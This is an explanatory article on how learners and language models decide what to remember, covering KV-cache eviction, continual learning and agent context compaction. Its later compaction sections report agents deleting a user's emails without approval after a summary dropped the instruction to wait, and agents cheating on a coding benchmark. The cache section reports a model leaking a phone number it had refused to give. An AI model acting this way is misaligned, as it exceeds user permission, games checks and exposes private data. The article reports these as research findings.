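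*Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a mathematical theory. In one example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 on odd-numbered tosses and 0.8 on even-numbered ones. Half of all tosses are heads on average, so a learner that ignores time can do no better than chance, while one that uses the toss number can be right 80% of the time. To discover the pattern, the learner must have kept some record of which results came on odd tosses and which on even ones. The total number of heads is all it would need for an ordinary coin, but that total doesn't reveal how the results differ between odd and even tosses.

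De Silva and colleagues give a neural network the time as an extra input. In one experiment, two tasks with opposite correct answers alternated every 20 steps. The network's error on future data fell towards zero, while standard methods, including one designed for continual learning, did far worse. Their main theorem guarantees eventual success if the true process belongs to a known finite family and the learner's hypotheses can come close to the best possible predictions.

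Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) found in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* that the way a network represents time is itself an inductive bias. Representing time as waves of different frequencies worked best when tasks alternated regularly. Powers of time (*t*, *t*², *t*³ and so on) worked best when the task drifted steadily in one direction, but did poorly on alternating tasks. A network that could see each example only once also needed almost ten times as many examples as one that could go back over its stored data.

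Prospective learning therefore helps a learner with wrong odds, provided that the odds change in a regular way. A network trained on data from ten summers can prepare for the eleventh, but it has no comparable basis for predicting a question about overheating if nobody has asked one before.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also have the opposite problem and lose its ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues documented this *loss of plasticity* in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which involved telling apart two kinds of ImageNet images. In one set of runs, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a linear model. The tasks hadn't become harder, and forgetting can't explain the fall because the researchers tested the network on the task it had just learned.

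Kumar and colleagues also found that their smallest network became less accurate over time unless they periodically erased it. Lewandowski and colleagues looked for this problem using a measure they call interactivity, which is roughly how much lower an agent's prediction errors are than those of a copy that has stopped learning. Ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity. Deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps that give deep networks their power, sustained it better as their size increased.

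Dohare's team found a less drastic method than erasing the network. Continual backpropagation keeps replacing a very small share of the network's units with fresh ones. It picks units with low *utility*, a running score based on how active a unit has been and how strongly it affects the units after it, and it exempts new units for a while so they have time to become useful. This restored the ability to learn through thousands of tasks. But the utility score has the same weakness as the Fisher score. A unit that responds only to a rare fault is inactive most of the time, so the method may replace it before the fault recurs.

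Large language models forget too when developers train them on new material. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts in three ways and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after training that changed all the weights, and by 71% after training with LoRA, a popular method that freezes the existing weights and adds a small set of adjustable ones. With their own method, it fell by 11% for the same amount of new learning. That method uses a model with a large table of memory slots, and each word activates only a few of them. Training updates only the slots that the new facts activate much more than ordinary training text does.

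This large improvement comes from an importance score. The method treats a slot as safe to change if ordinary text seldom uses it, which is a good rule for protecting common knowledge. But such a slot could hold an obscure fact, and a test of general knowledge would probably not reveal that the fact had been lost.

Another approach changes how the model learns instead of which weights may move. Also in 2025, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with training on examples of correct answers. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning had damaged old abilities much less. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task differed from those it would have given before training. Reinforcement learning builds on answers that the model already produces, so it tends to find a solution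 close to the model's earlier behaviour, while written examples can train the model to give answers it would never have produced.

In January 2026 Shenfeld and other colleagues extended this to tasks without a reward. They showed the model a worked example, let it answer with the example in view, and trained it to answer that way without the example. A single model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones. These methods rest on the assumption that the model's present behaviour is worth preserving in general, so they need no list of important weights or facts. This protects what the model already knows but doesn't help decide which parts of a new text it should learn.

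### Keeping what is surprising

Some recent networks decide this by surprise. At the end of 2024, Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research introduced Titans, a design in which a small memory network continues to learn while the model reads. For each piece of text *x*ₜ, the memory *M* tries to recall a value from a cue, and the gradient of its error serves as the measure of surprise. The update is

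*S*ₜ = *η*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = (1 − *α*ₜ) *M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ.

The gradient term is large when the text differs from what the memory would have recalled. The term with *η* carries some of the surprise forward, so the memory also records what comes just after a surprising event. The factor *α* makes old content fade. If *α* stays at 0.01 and nothing refreshes an item, less than 1% of it remains after 500 steps. During its main training, the model learns how to set all three quantities for each input, so the training tasks influence how much weight surprise gets.

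A good argument for storing surprises is that a learner which keeps its predictor and every exception can reconstruct everything else, as with the compressed log of "sensor normal" entries.

When there are too many exceptions to keep, how surprising each one is doesn't show how useful it will be. The safe's code and a ticket number can be equally surprising, and a memory that stored inputs only for being surprising would fill up with pure noise, the most surprising input.

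Useful information can also arrive without surprise. Suppose a pump gets warmer by 0.1°C a day, and the memory moves its expected temperature halfway towards each new reading. No reading is then more than 0.2°C above the expected temperature. After 300 days, the pump is 30°C hotter, but no single reading has stood out, and the memory has overwritten the original temperature, which would have revealed the change.

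Titans did well on tests in which a model must find a fact hidden in more than two million tokens of text. These results are evidence that its memory can retain an isolated detail for a long time, but weaker evidence that surprise predicts usefulness, because the designers of such tests typically insert the fact into unrelated text, where it is bound to stand out. The engineer's remark about a hot test unit would be a harder case, since it came up in a meeting about pumps where nobody found it remarkable.

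## Language models that compress a text before seeing the question

In tests that hide a fact in a text, the model usually sees the text before the question. Researchers can instead vary the timing, giving a model the same text and amount of memory but showing it the question either before or after it decides what to keep. The difference in accuracy measures how much the model loses by deciding before it sees the question, which nobody can measure so directly for a note-taker or a particle collider. Compression done with the question in view is called *query-aware*, and compression done before the question is known is called *query-agnostic*.

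### Reading the question first

Recurrent language models, such as Mamba, compress what they have read into a state of fixed size, which they update with each new token. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of such a model reading a long article about Galileo and being asked when he moved to Florence. If the question comes before the article, the model has to keep only that fact, but if it comes after, the model has to keep every fact that someone might ask about.

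They make this precise with *set disjointness*, the standard problem in communication theory of deciding whether two lists have any element in common. Suppose a model reads list A, with 1,000 numbers, and then list B, with 10. It has to store all of A, because any of those numbers may turn up in B. If B comes first, it stores 10 numbers and checks each number in A as it arrives. The memory it needs therefore depends on which list comes first, just as the INDEX problem is hard only when the data come before the position.

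If the model reads both lists twice, their order no longer matters. It can ignore A and store B on the first reading, then check A against B on the second. Arora and colleagues prove that one recurrent design that reads twice needs only about enough memory to store the shorter list. They also prove that repetition doesn't help in this way for another family of models, based on convolutions.

They then repeated the text and question in the prompts of 16 small language models, and accuracy on six tasks rose by an average of 11.0 points. Two of the 16 were transformers, which keep a record of every token instead of a fixed-size state, and these gained 8.6 and 10.0 points. Much of the improvement must therefore have a cause other than the fixed-size state, perhaps that a model processes the second copy of the text with the question already in its context. A separate test on lists gives cleaner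 evidence about memory. Recurrent models did better when the shorter list came first, and the difference tended to be larger for models with smaller states.

Developers have since combined the two designs. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from autumn 2025, have about three layers with a fixed-size state for every layer with ordinary attention. Alibaba used the same mixture in Qwen3.5 in February 2026. The attention layers still keep a record that grows with the text, so these hybrids only reduce the storage problem.

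### Trimming a cache

A transformer keeps a record of the text it has read in its KV cache. For each token, every layer stores several pairs of a *key*, which the model uses to find the entry, and a *value*, which holds its content. To produce the next token, the model compares its current state with all the keys to compute attention weights, which add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. *KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one model whose parameters take up 28 gigabytes, the cache for 120,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes.

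*Eviction* makes the cache smaller by deleting entries:

1. The model reads the text and fills the cache.
2. The method scores each entry, usually by how much attention it receives from some chosen stretch of text.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring entries that fit the budget and deletes the rest.
4. The model answers from the entries that remain.

SnapKV, a widely used method, scores each entry by how much attention it gets from the last 64 tokens. If those tokens include a question about the deadline for the new pump, entries about the deadline get most of the attention and are kept, while entries about the hot test unit get almost none and are deleted. The deleted entries are then unavailable if the manager asks about overheating. The attention weights on the remaining entries still add up to 1, so the calculation doesn't show that any are missing.

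Kim and colleagues tested SnapKV on SQuAD, a benchmark with several questions about each passage. SnapKV was accurate when it reread the passage and trimmed the cache for each question, but much less accurate when it trimmed the cache for the first question and reused it for the others. Rereading avoids the problem, but it gives up the main benefit of a stored cache, which is reading a long document once and then answering many questions about it.

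KVzip replaces the question with an instruction to repeat the text. It feeds the text to the model a second time and scores each cache entry by the largest attention weight it receives during the repetition. The reasoning is that a cache from which the model can reproduce the whole text should be enough to answer any question about it.

On most of 12 benchmarks, KVzip could delete about 70% of the cache with little or no loss of accuracy, while older methods often lost accuracy after deleting 10%. The share of information lost can be smaller than the share of entries deleted, because each token has entries in many layers and the model can predict much of ordinary text without them. The result shows that a full cache is highly redundant, but it is weaker evidence about a learner that has already removed the redundancy and must start to delete details.

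In one example, the model refused to give out a person's phone number from the text when it had the full cache, but gave the number when the cache was trimmed to 40%. The score measured only what the model needed to repeat the text, not whatever had led it to refuse.

### Hiding the question from existing methods

Most published tests of eviction give the scoring method access to the question. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured the effect of this in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*. They tested six methods on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using RULER, a benchmark of artificial texts with about 8,000 tokens each. They deleted 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the cache, once with access to the question and once without it, and kept everything else the same.

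They compared each method with the best of three simple rules: delete at random, keep the keys with the smallest magnitude, or keep the start of the text and its most recent part. The last rule was usually the best. The table gives each method's average lead over the best simple rule, in points out of 100, across 36 combinations of model, task type and budget.

| Method | Basis of the score | Lead with question hidden | Lead with question visible | Gain from seeing it |
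|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyDiff | How unusual the key is | 17.1 | 18.3 | 1.1 |
| TOVA | Attention from the last token | 9.5 | 19.8 | 10.3 |
| AdaKV | As SnapKV, with a budget that varies within the model | −1.8 | 15.4 | 17.2 |
| ExpectedAttention | A statistical estimate of future attention | −5.1 | −2.7 | 2.4 |
| SnapKV | Attention from the last 64 tokens | −6.6 | 13.2 | 19.8 |
| H2O | Attention from the whole text | −13.3 | −11.2 | 2.1 |

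When the question was visible, TOVA came first and SnapKV beat the simple rules in 25 of 36 combinations. Hiding the question put KeyDiff first, reduced SnapKV's wins over the simple rules to 13, and dropped it behind ExpectedAttention. Luo and colleagues conclude that only KeyDiff, which won in 31 combinations, consistently beats the simple rules, although TOVA won in 21 and kept a clear average lead over them.

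The methods whose scores gave the question the most weight gained the most. The question can fill much of SnapKV's 64-token window, makes up about 0.4% of the total in H2O's score, and is not used in KeyDiff's. This suggests that SnapKV's good results come largely from finding what is relevant to the question, and that its score is a poor measure of general importance. Luo and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because it rests on how only six methods ranked.

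H2O's results aren't comparable with the others because H2O needs different software to calculate attention. When the researchers ran other methods on that software, scores fell by 22.1 points, more than H2O's deficit, so they withdrew any claim about H2O's rank.

The disadvantage of deciding early looks much smaller when the best method that sees the question is compared with the best that doesn't. TOVA beat the simple rules by 19.8 points with the question visible, and KeyDiff beat them by 17.1 with the question hidden. In one of the hardest tests, with 90% of the cache deleted, KeyDiff scored 66.3 without seeing the question, while TOVA scored 50.0 and SnapKV 23.0 after seeing it. The model scored 99.3 with its full cache, so even the methods that saw the question discarded a lot of useful information they could have kept.

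How well KeyDiff, which keeps unusual keys without using the question, works also depends on the kind of text. RULER hides facts in repetitive filler, so the facts' keys stand out. On LongBench, a benchmark of mostly natural texts, other methods matched or beat KeyDiff, and on one model it did slightly worse than the simple rules. When Shi (2026) cut the cache to 5% in *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing*, KeyDiff scored 19.1 on LongBench with Qwen3-8B, while keeping the start and the most recent part of the text scored 28.1.

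### The best possible compressor

*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) calculates the limits for methods that shorten the text instead of the cache. These limits help separate the error that is unavoidable when deciding early from the error caused by a method's faults, which comparing existing methods can't do. The *rate* is the length of the shortened text divided by that of the original, and the *distortion* is the average error in the model's answers. The limit D\*(R) is the lowest distortion that any compressor can achieve at a rate of at most R.

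A query-agnostic compressor shortens text x to m with probability P(m | x), which is set before the question arrives. The best probabilities minimise the average error over all texts and questions, subject to a limit on length. Both the error and the length are linear in these probabilities, so linear programming can find the exact optimum for short texts. A query-aware compressor can use different probabilities for each question.

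For example, suppose a compressor must reduce three random bits to one before it knows which bit the question will ask for. No criterion does better than storing the majority value, which gives the wrong answer to 25% of questions. A compressor that knows the question can store the requested bit and make no errors, so the 25% error rate comes from compressing before the question is known.

Nagle and colleagues tested existing methods on artificial texts made of zeros and ones, and compared them with the best possible compression with and without the question. Most methods were far from both limits. QuerySelect, which uses the question, did much better than a similar method that does not. Only Adaptive QuerySelect, an improved version, beat the best possible compression without the question.

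On those texts, Adaptive QuerySelect therefore did better than any query-agnostic criterion could have, so part of the loss from compressing before seeing the question is unavoidable. The other query-aware methods did worse than an ideal compressor that hadn't seen the question, which means that query-agnostic criteria could still improve a lot. The ideal compressor uses the true probability of every question, which practical compressors don't have. It still has some loss, and a learner using the wrong probabilities would do worse.

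### What each method assumes people will ask

A query-agnostic method needs a substitute for the missing question. KVzip uses a repetition of the whole text, on the implicit assumption that people may ask about any part of it. *EchoPress* (Lin, Geng and Bourgeat, 2026) rests on the same assumption but estimates most of KVzip's scores from calculations the model already did while reading. For a text of 128,000 tokens, this cuts the extra time from 77 seconds to about 4 on Qwen3-8B, with similar accuracy overall.

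*KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) assumes that questions will concern the parts of a text that stand out. Its method uses KeyDiff to find tokens with unusual keys, repeats only those tokens to the model, and keeps the cache entries that receive the most attention. With 2% of the cache, it averaged 33.0 on LongBench with Qwen3-8B, about twice KVzip's 16.1, while the full cache scored 47.2. With 10%, the gap narrowed to 43.9 against 41.6. KVzip remained ahead on a task that requires completing code from several files, where the useful evidence is spread widely.

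*TaskPress* (Park and Hwang, 2026) puts its assumption about later questions into a written description of the task. For a detective story, the description might tell the model to track physical evidence, suspicious behaviour and alibis. The method then keeps the cache entries that attract attention from this description. With 75% of the cache deleted, accuracy on questions about stories was 30.1% with the right description and about 28% with descriptions of other question-answering tasks. On RULER, using the description for stories lowered the score from 62.2 to 58.7. These losses are modest, but the tasks are similar in that they all involve finding information in a text. Park and Hwang warn that performance could fall more if someone asked a coding question during a session meant for summaries.

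Shi's Attic-KV method has the model write six questions that a reader is likely to ask and answer each by quoting the text. It then feeds these questions and answers back to the model, along with the tokens that have unusual keys, and keeps the cache entries that receive the most attention. It feeds back more of a text that is dense with facts than of one that is mostly prose.

Another of Shi's experiments shows why the answers matter. With 5% of the cache, Qwen3-8B scored 93.5 on RULER when the method chose entries using the question and its correct answer, against 94.7 with the full cache. It scored only 47.0 when the method used the question alone. While reading a question about a supplier, the model attends to the word "supplier", and it attends to the supplier's name only while producing the answer. Attic-KV scored 81.8 without seeing the question, so choosing entries by guessing likely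 answers worked far better than choosing them from the actual question alone.

Shi takes the score of 93.5 as proof that 5% of the cache has enough room, but it proves this only for one known question at a time. A cache that must serve many questions needs room for all their answers. In a second experiment, Shi had the method repeat every sentence that a question could ask about, and texts with few such sentences then scored between 98.5 and 100. For those texts, one small cache could hold everything needed, and the difficulty was identifying what to keep.

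### Where the loss remains

How far the score drops depends strongly on how much of the cache is kept. The table shows RULER scores for Qwen3-8B on texts of about 4,000 tokens. With the full cache, the model scores 96.5. KVzip+ is a refined version of KVzip.

| Share of cache kept | KVzip+ | KV² | Attic-KV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96.2 | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| 20% | 96.0 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| 10% | 93.0 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
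| 5% | 58.6 | 76.8 | 82.1 |
| 3% | 31.5 | 67.0 | 73.4 |

When 20% or more of the cache is kept, deciding early barely lowers performance, and the choice of criterion hardly matters. At 3% and 5%, Attic-KV recovers a little over 60% of the performance that KVzip+ loses. It does about as well on 14 natural-text tasks from LongBench at 5%, where KVzip+ scored 28.6, Attic-KV 40.6 and the full cache 47.1. Adding tokens that other researchers had trained to help a model read a trimmed cache raised Attic-KV's score to 42.4.

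Much more of the loss remains when one cache is used for many questions. Shi tested this with LooGLE, whose main set has 1,951 questions about 105 long documents, or about 19 per document. Shi compressed each document once, to 5%, and then asked all the questions about it. On a measure of how closely the answers matched the wording of the correct answers, the full cache scored 65.7, KVzip+ 28.1 and Attic-KV 36.2. Attic-KV's better guess removed only about a fifth of KVzip+'s loss, or a third with the trained tokens. These documents are also much longer than the RULER texts, so the number of questions may not be the only reason more of the loss remains.

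Texts in which every line might matter are hard too. Some RULER tasks consist entirely of statements that pair a label with a value, and the question asks for one of them. Such texts resemble the random bits in INDEX. The full cache scored 100 on both tasks of this kind. With 5% of the cache, Attic-KV scored 51.2 and 32.1, and with 3% it scored 14.0 and 1.9. TaskPress had the same weakness even with a quarter of the cache, scoring 10.6 and 1.0 on longer versions with another model. KVzip+ did slightly better than Attic-KV on one of the two tasks at 5%, because repeating everything is reasonable when every line is equally likely to be asked about.

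Compression also lowers accuracy on questions that depend on the whole text or on its exact form. In tests by Lin and colleagues that kept 10% of the cache, KVzip's score for finding hidden facts in RULER fell only from 100 to 92.8, but its score for identifying the most common words fell from 98.9 to 78.2. EchoPress scored higher than KVzip on the hidden facts (95.5) but much lower on the common words (59.4). Code completion scores fell from 64.5 to 47.0 with KVzip and to 37.6 with EchoPress.

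A criterion that protects one kind of detail can also lose another. A LongBench task asks which numbered paragraph matches a summary, so the answer is a label such as "Paragraph 7". When the model repeats a text in order, it can predict that 7 follows 6 without attending to the original text, so the labels receive little attention and the method deletes them. Shi split the repeated text into scattered pieces, so the model had to attend to the original labels. The score on the paragraph task rose from 59 to 78.7, but the average on RULER fell from 81.8 to 69.8. The score on one of the tasks made of labelled values fell from 57 to 5. Neither cache was better for every question, which is the situation Blackwell's theorem describes.

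The choice of benchmark can therefore determine which criterion appears best. Shi leaves the paragraph task and a paragraph-counting task out of the main LongBench average because their questions aren't about content. On the remaining 14 tasks, Attic-KV scored 40.6 and KVgrad, a method that repeats the whole text but scores entries differently, scored 40.3. On all 16 tasks, KVgrad led by 41.7 to 38.5. KVgrad kept nearly all of the model's accuracy on the paragraph task, so that task's labels can be saved, but at the same budget KVgrad scored ten points lower than Attic-KV on the shorter RULER texts.

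These benchmarks mostly use familiar kinds of questions, which suits a method where a model guesses what readers will ask. Six likely questions about the pump meeting would probably cover the decisions, the deadlines and who was responsible. The engineer's remark might be kept because its wording was unusual or the budget was large. At a budget of 3%, the remark would have to fit alongside the answers to all six questions, and the scores above don't show how often such a remark would be kept.

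## Keeping the original record and deciding later

A learner that keeps its whole record doesn't have to guess which remark will matter. It can wait for a question and then look for the answer. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, recommends this for people and machines alike, because observations are the basis of everything a learner will ever know about itself and its place in the world. He estimates that a human brain has room for a lifetime of them:

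1. About 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each give 10¹⁴ synapses.
2. If each synapse stores 3 bits, the brain can hold 3 × 10¹⁴ bits.
3. A lifetime lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, which leaves 10⁵ bits for each second.

Schmidhuber compares this rate to that of a movie with reasonable resolution. He later assumed that only half the brain's capacity stores raw data but allowed 6 bits per synapse, which gives the same result. The figures for the brain are rough, but the total of about 37.5 terabytes now fits on a few hard drives.

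Some learners observe far more than a person does. The CMS detector produces about a megabyte of data per collision, so storing all 40 million collisions that occur each second would fill those drives in about one second.

Even a learner that can store all its observations can't store everything it could work out from them, as the ALBA post also pointed out. A hundred sensor readings have about 10³⁰ subsets, and someone might ask for the average of any subset. The learner can calculate that average from the readings when asked, so the readings are still the best thing to keep. But calculation takes time, and the learner may not be able to answer a hard question by the time the answer is needed.

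### Deletion as an irreversible choice

Suppose keeping a record costs $1, and there is a 5% chance that it will turn out to be worth $50. The expected benefit is $2.50, so keeping the record has an expected net gain of $1.50. If the learner could delete it and buy another copy for $10 when needed, deleting it would be better, with an expected gain of 5% × $40, or $2. If deletion is final, the learner gains nothing by deleting the record and should keep it.

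*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year studied choices that can't be undone. For example, a country can't get a wilderness back after developing it, so preserving it for now keeps both options open. The OECD uses the term *quasi-option value* for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting.

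Suppose the record has a 5% chance of bringing in 50, but only if the learner keeps it for ten years at a cost of 1 per year. If the learner must commit now to all ten years, it expects to lose 7.5, so it should delete the record. But if it will find out after one year whether the record is going to matter, it can pay 1 for the first year and pay the remaining 9 only if the record will matter. Its expected gain is then 0.05 × (50 − 9) − 1 = 1.05, so it should keep the record for now.

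This result holds for all-or-nothing choices but not always when the decision-maker can choose any amount. Memory often allows intermediate choices, since a learner can keep a record at any level of detail from an outline to the full original.

The argument also depends on the 5% chance of needing the record. In the original example, keeping the record is worthwhile if that chance is above 2%. If the learner knows only that the chance lies between 1% and 10%, the expected net value of keeping the record could be anywhere from −0.5 to 4. The learner could instead compare its possible regrets. Keeping a useless record wastes 1, while deleting one that turns out to be worth 50 loses a net 49, so a learner that wants to avoid the larger regret keeps the record.

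The same reasoning applies to every other record with those stakes. If the learner has a thousand of them and the true chance is 1%, it gives up 1,000 to keep them all and gets back 500 on average. If it has room for only a hundred, the rule gives it no way to choose which hundred to keep. When the question is unforeseen, the learner also doesn't know what the record might be worth.

Lin and colleagues, who earlier compared memories by the losses they lead to, include the price of looking something up. Let *c*₀ be the cost of keeping the record, *c* the cost of consulting it, and *G* the amount by which it would improve the decision at hand. Because the learner can decide whether to look after it has seen the question, the record's net value is

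E[max(*G* − *c*, 0)] − *c*₀.

If consulting the record costs 5, the net value in the example is 0.05 × 45 − 1, or 1.25. If a search finds the record only half the time, *G* falls to 25 and the net value falls to zero. An archive that nobody can search reliably may therefore not be worth keeping, even if it contains the answer.

### What happens when an agent compacts its record

AI agents face this choice whenever they compact their records. Typically the agent stops work while a model writes a summary, then continues with the summary in place of the older record. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) reports that this often happens when the context window is 70–90% full, while *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 90–95%. According to *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic recommends compacting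 much sooner for some tasks, at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. Earlier compaction can help because models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it contains everything they need.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 of the prompts that agent systems use to request these summaries. Twenty-one call for decisions or next steps, which require the summarizing model to interpret the record as well as shorten it. Min and Chen then used an automatic judge to check nearly 27,000 summary entries from OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. At most 3.4% of the entries for exact identifiers had no source in the agent's observations or its previous summary, compared with up to 67.7% of the entries for open tasks.

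In one run, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including some the friend had not requested. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs and found that 29 failed when the agent carried out a specific entry in the summary. In 25 of those 29, the agent's observations either did not support the entry or contradicted it. These counts cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how often compaction causes failure. On a separate set of 168 tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history and 76.8% with summaries.

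Omissions made up about 90% of the failures in the tests by Chen and colleagues. One agent was looking for a first name shared by two people from different industries. Its summary listed only two of its three candidates. The omitted one was the right answer, and the agent never finished checking it.

The Slipstream system briefly postpones the decision about what to keep. The agent carries on with its full record while another model writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent has used in the meantime, and the system corrects the summary if it doesn't. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points. In these tests, between 88% and 100% of errors first showed up within three steps, so a short delay was enough to catch most of them. But the delay averaged only two to four steps, so it doesn't protect a fact that the agent first needs the next day.

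### Losing the rules but keeping the task

Summaries are especially likely to lose instructions about how to do a task. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when a scripted message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, which suggests that losing the instruction explains much of the problem but not all of it.

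In a wider test, Wang and colleagues placed instructions in histories that were mostly about 100,000 tokens long, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. The test was hard because the instruction usually appeared only once, at the very start, and mostly small or open models wrote the summaries. Salle and colleagues found much better results in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries kept 81% of 269 user requirements. Those summaries lost 6% of the statements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

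The same pattern appears when one agent hands its work to another. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that handover notes limited to 25 words kept nearly all the facts the next agent needed, but were less reliable at keeping restrictions on using those facts, such as "for the scheduler only". On a scale where 1 means every restriction survived, these notes scored about 0.57, compared with about 0.80 for notes without a length limit.

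Simple fixed rules can prevent much of this loss. In one remedy for the email problem, a small model reads each message from the user and copies any standing instruction to a separate list, which the program adds to every summary. This kept over 90% of the instructions. Semenov and Dorofeev's system never deletes a user's messages. It first removes old records of actions, such as edits to a file, because the agent can still inspect the file. In one session, an agent using this system completed 89 tasks and processed 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

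These rules work because their designers know that later steps will depend on the user's instructions, and that the agent has no other copy of them. They also follow from the argument about irreversible choices, since the safest information to delete is whatever is easiest to get back.

### Long tasks that rarely need their history

Other evidence suggests that agents seldom need their full history in view. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks, such as repairing software and combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agents had to compact their records whenever these reached a limit, which ranged from 6,000 to 36,000 tokens. Accuracy was between 3.7 points lower and 5.6 points higher than with the full history. For each model, it fell by more than 2 points in at most 5 of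 the 22 settings, while the estimated cost of running the agent fell by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8.

They then made the agents compact after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Opus 4.5 solved 70.2%, compared with 70.0% when it kept its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4%, compared with 84.4% when it kept its full history.

The second experiment is stronger evidence, because many of these tasks are not very long. With the full history, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on SWE-bench Verified never went above 18,000 tokens, so a limit of 36,000 would not have affected them.

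Salle and colleagues studied longer runs, in which agents replicated research papers, rebuilt programs or trained small language models. Changing the compaction limit from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did much worse on the research papers when compaction came early, scoring 0.38 at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

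They argue that such benchmarks suit compaction because the goal is fixed and the agent's work stays on disk, where the agent can reread it. The task's rules have no such backup. The program-building task included three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them, and by the tenth, about two were missing. Opus 4.6 lost far fewer than the GPT models. The cheating that the researchers observed began before the first compaction, so the missing rules didn't cause it, but an agent that behaves well at the start could still break a rule once it is missing from the summary. A test score that measures only whether the program works would not reveal the loss.

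Belcak and colleagues also describe a task, much like INDEX, in which an agent must be able to report any one of a growing series of coin tosses. Compaction is certain to make the agent fail at this task, so they save every message and give the agent a tool to search them. Their results give good reason to keep most of the history out of the model's view, but they don't show that an agent can safely delete it.

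### A summary with a searchable archive

Lin and colleagues measured how much an archive adds to a summary. The language model DeepSeek Flash summarized each history in at most 4,096 bytes without seeing the questions. DeepSeek Flash and a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then each answered 3,075 questions using the summary, up to 4,096 bytes of archive passages found by keyword search, both, or the full history. The questions came from LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, which mostly test recall of long conversations, and PersonaMem, which tests whether a model responds to a user's changing preferences. Scores are out of 100.

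| Test and answering model | No history | Summary | Search | Both | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, DeepSeek Flash | 16.7 | 39.7 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | 22.5 | 44.6 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 53.8 |
| LongMemEval-S, DeepSeek Flash | 8.0 | 38.8 | 41.0 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| LongMemEval-S, GPT-4.1-mini | 9.8 | 45.0 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 66.2 |
| PersonaMem, DeepSeek Flash | 45.7 | 58.1 | 56.9 | 59.6 | 62.6 |
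| PersonaMem, GPT-4.1-mini | 36.5 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 59.8 | 59.3 |

On LongMemEval-S, adding the archive closed three-quarters of the gap between the summary and the full history for DeepSeek Flash, and nine-tenths for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of this gain may come from having twice as much text to read. On PersonaMem, the archive added only 1.5 and 3.9 points, and the smaller figure could be chance. The summary and archive together beat the full history on LoCoMo because of trick questions about things that never came up in the conversations. On the questions that had answers, the full history was about two points ahead.

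Whether the summary saves tokens depends on how many questions it is used to answer. LoCoMo has about 200 questions per conversation, so the tokens used to write each summary are divided among many questions. Including that share, DeepSeek Flash used about 2,300 tokens per question, compared with 32,000 with the full history. LongMemEval-S has one question per history, and summarizing and searching used slightly more tokens there than reading the full history.

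KVMem, from Chai and colleagues, keeps the KV cache from the model's first reading of the text, so the model doesn't have to process a passage again. It divides the history into blocks of 32 tokens, stored in ordinary memory and on disk, and at each step loads the blocks that best match what the model is working on. The table compares its scores, again out of 100, with those of a summary alone and a summary plus a text search.

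| Test | Summary | Summary and search | KVMem | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | 45.6 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 86.6 |
| AgentLongBench, up to 256,000 tokens | 15.8 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 59.5 |
| AgentLongBench, 1 million tokens | 32.0 | 42.0 | 50.0 | too long |
| MemoryAgentBench, over 256,000 tokens | 27.5 | 34.8 | 41.0 | too long |

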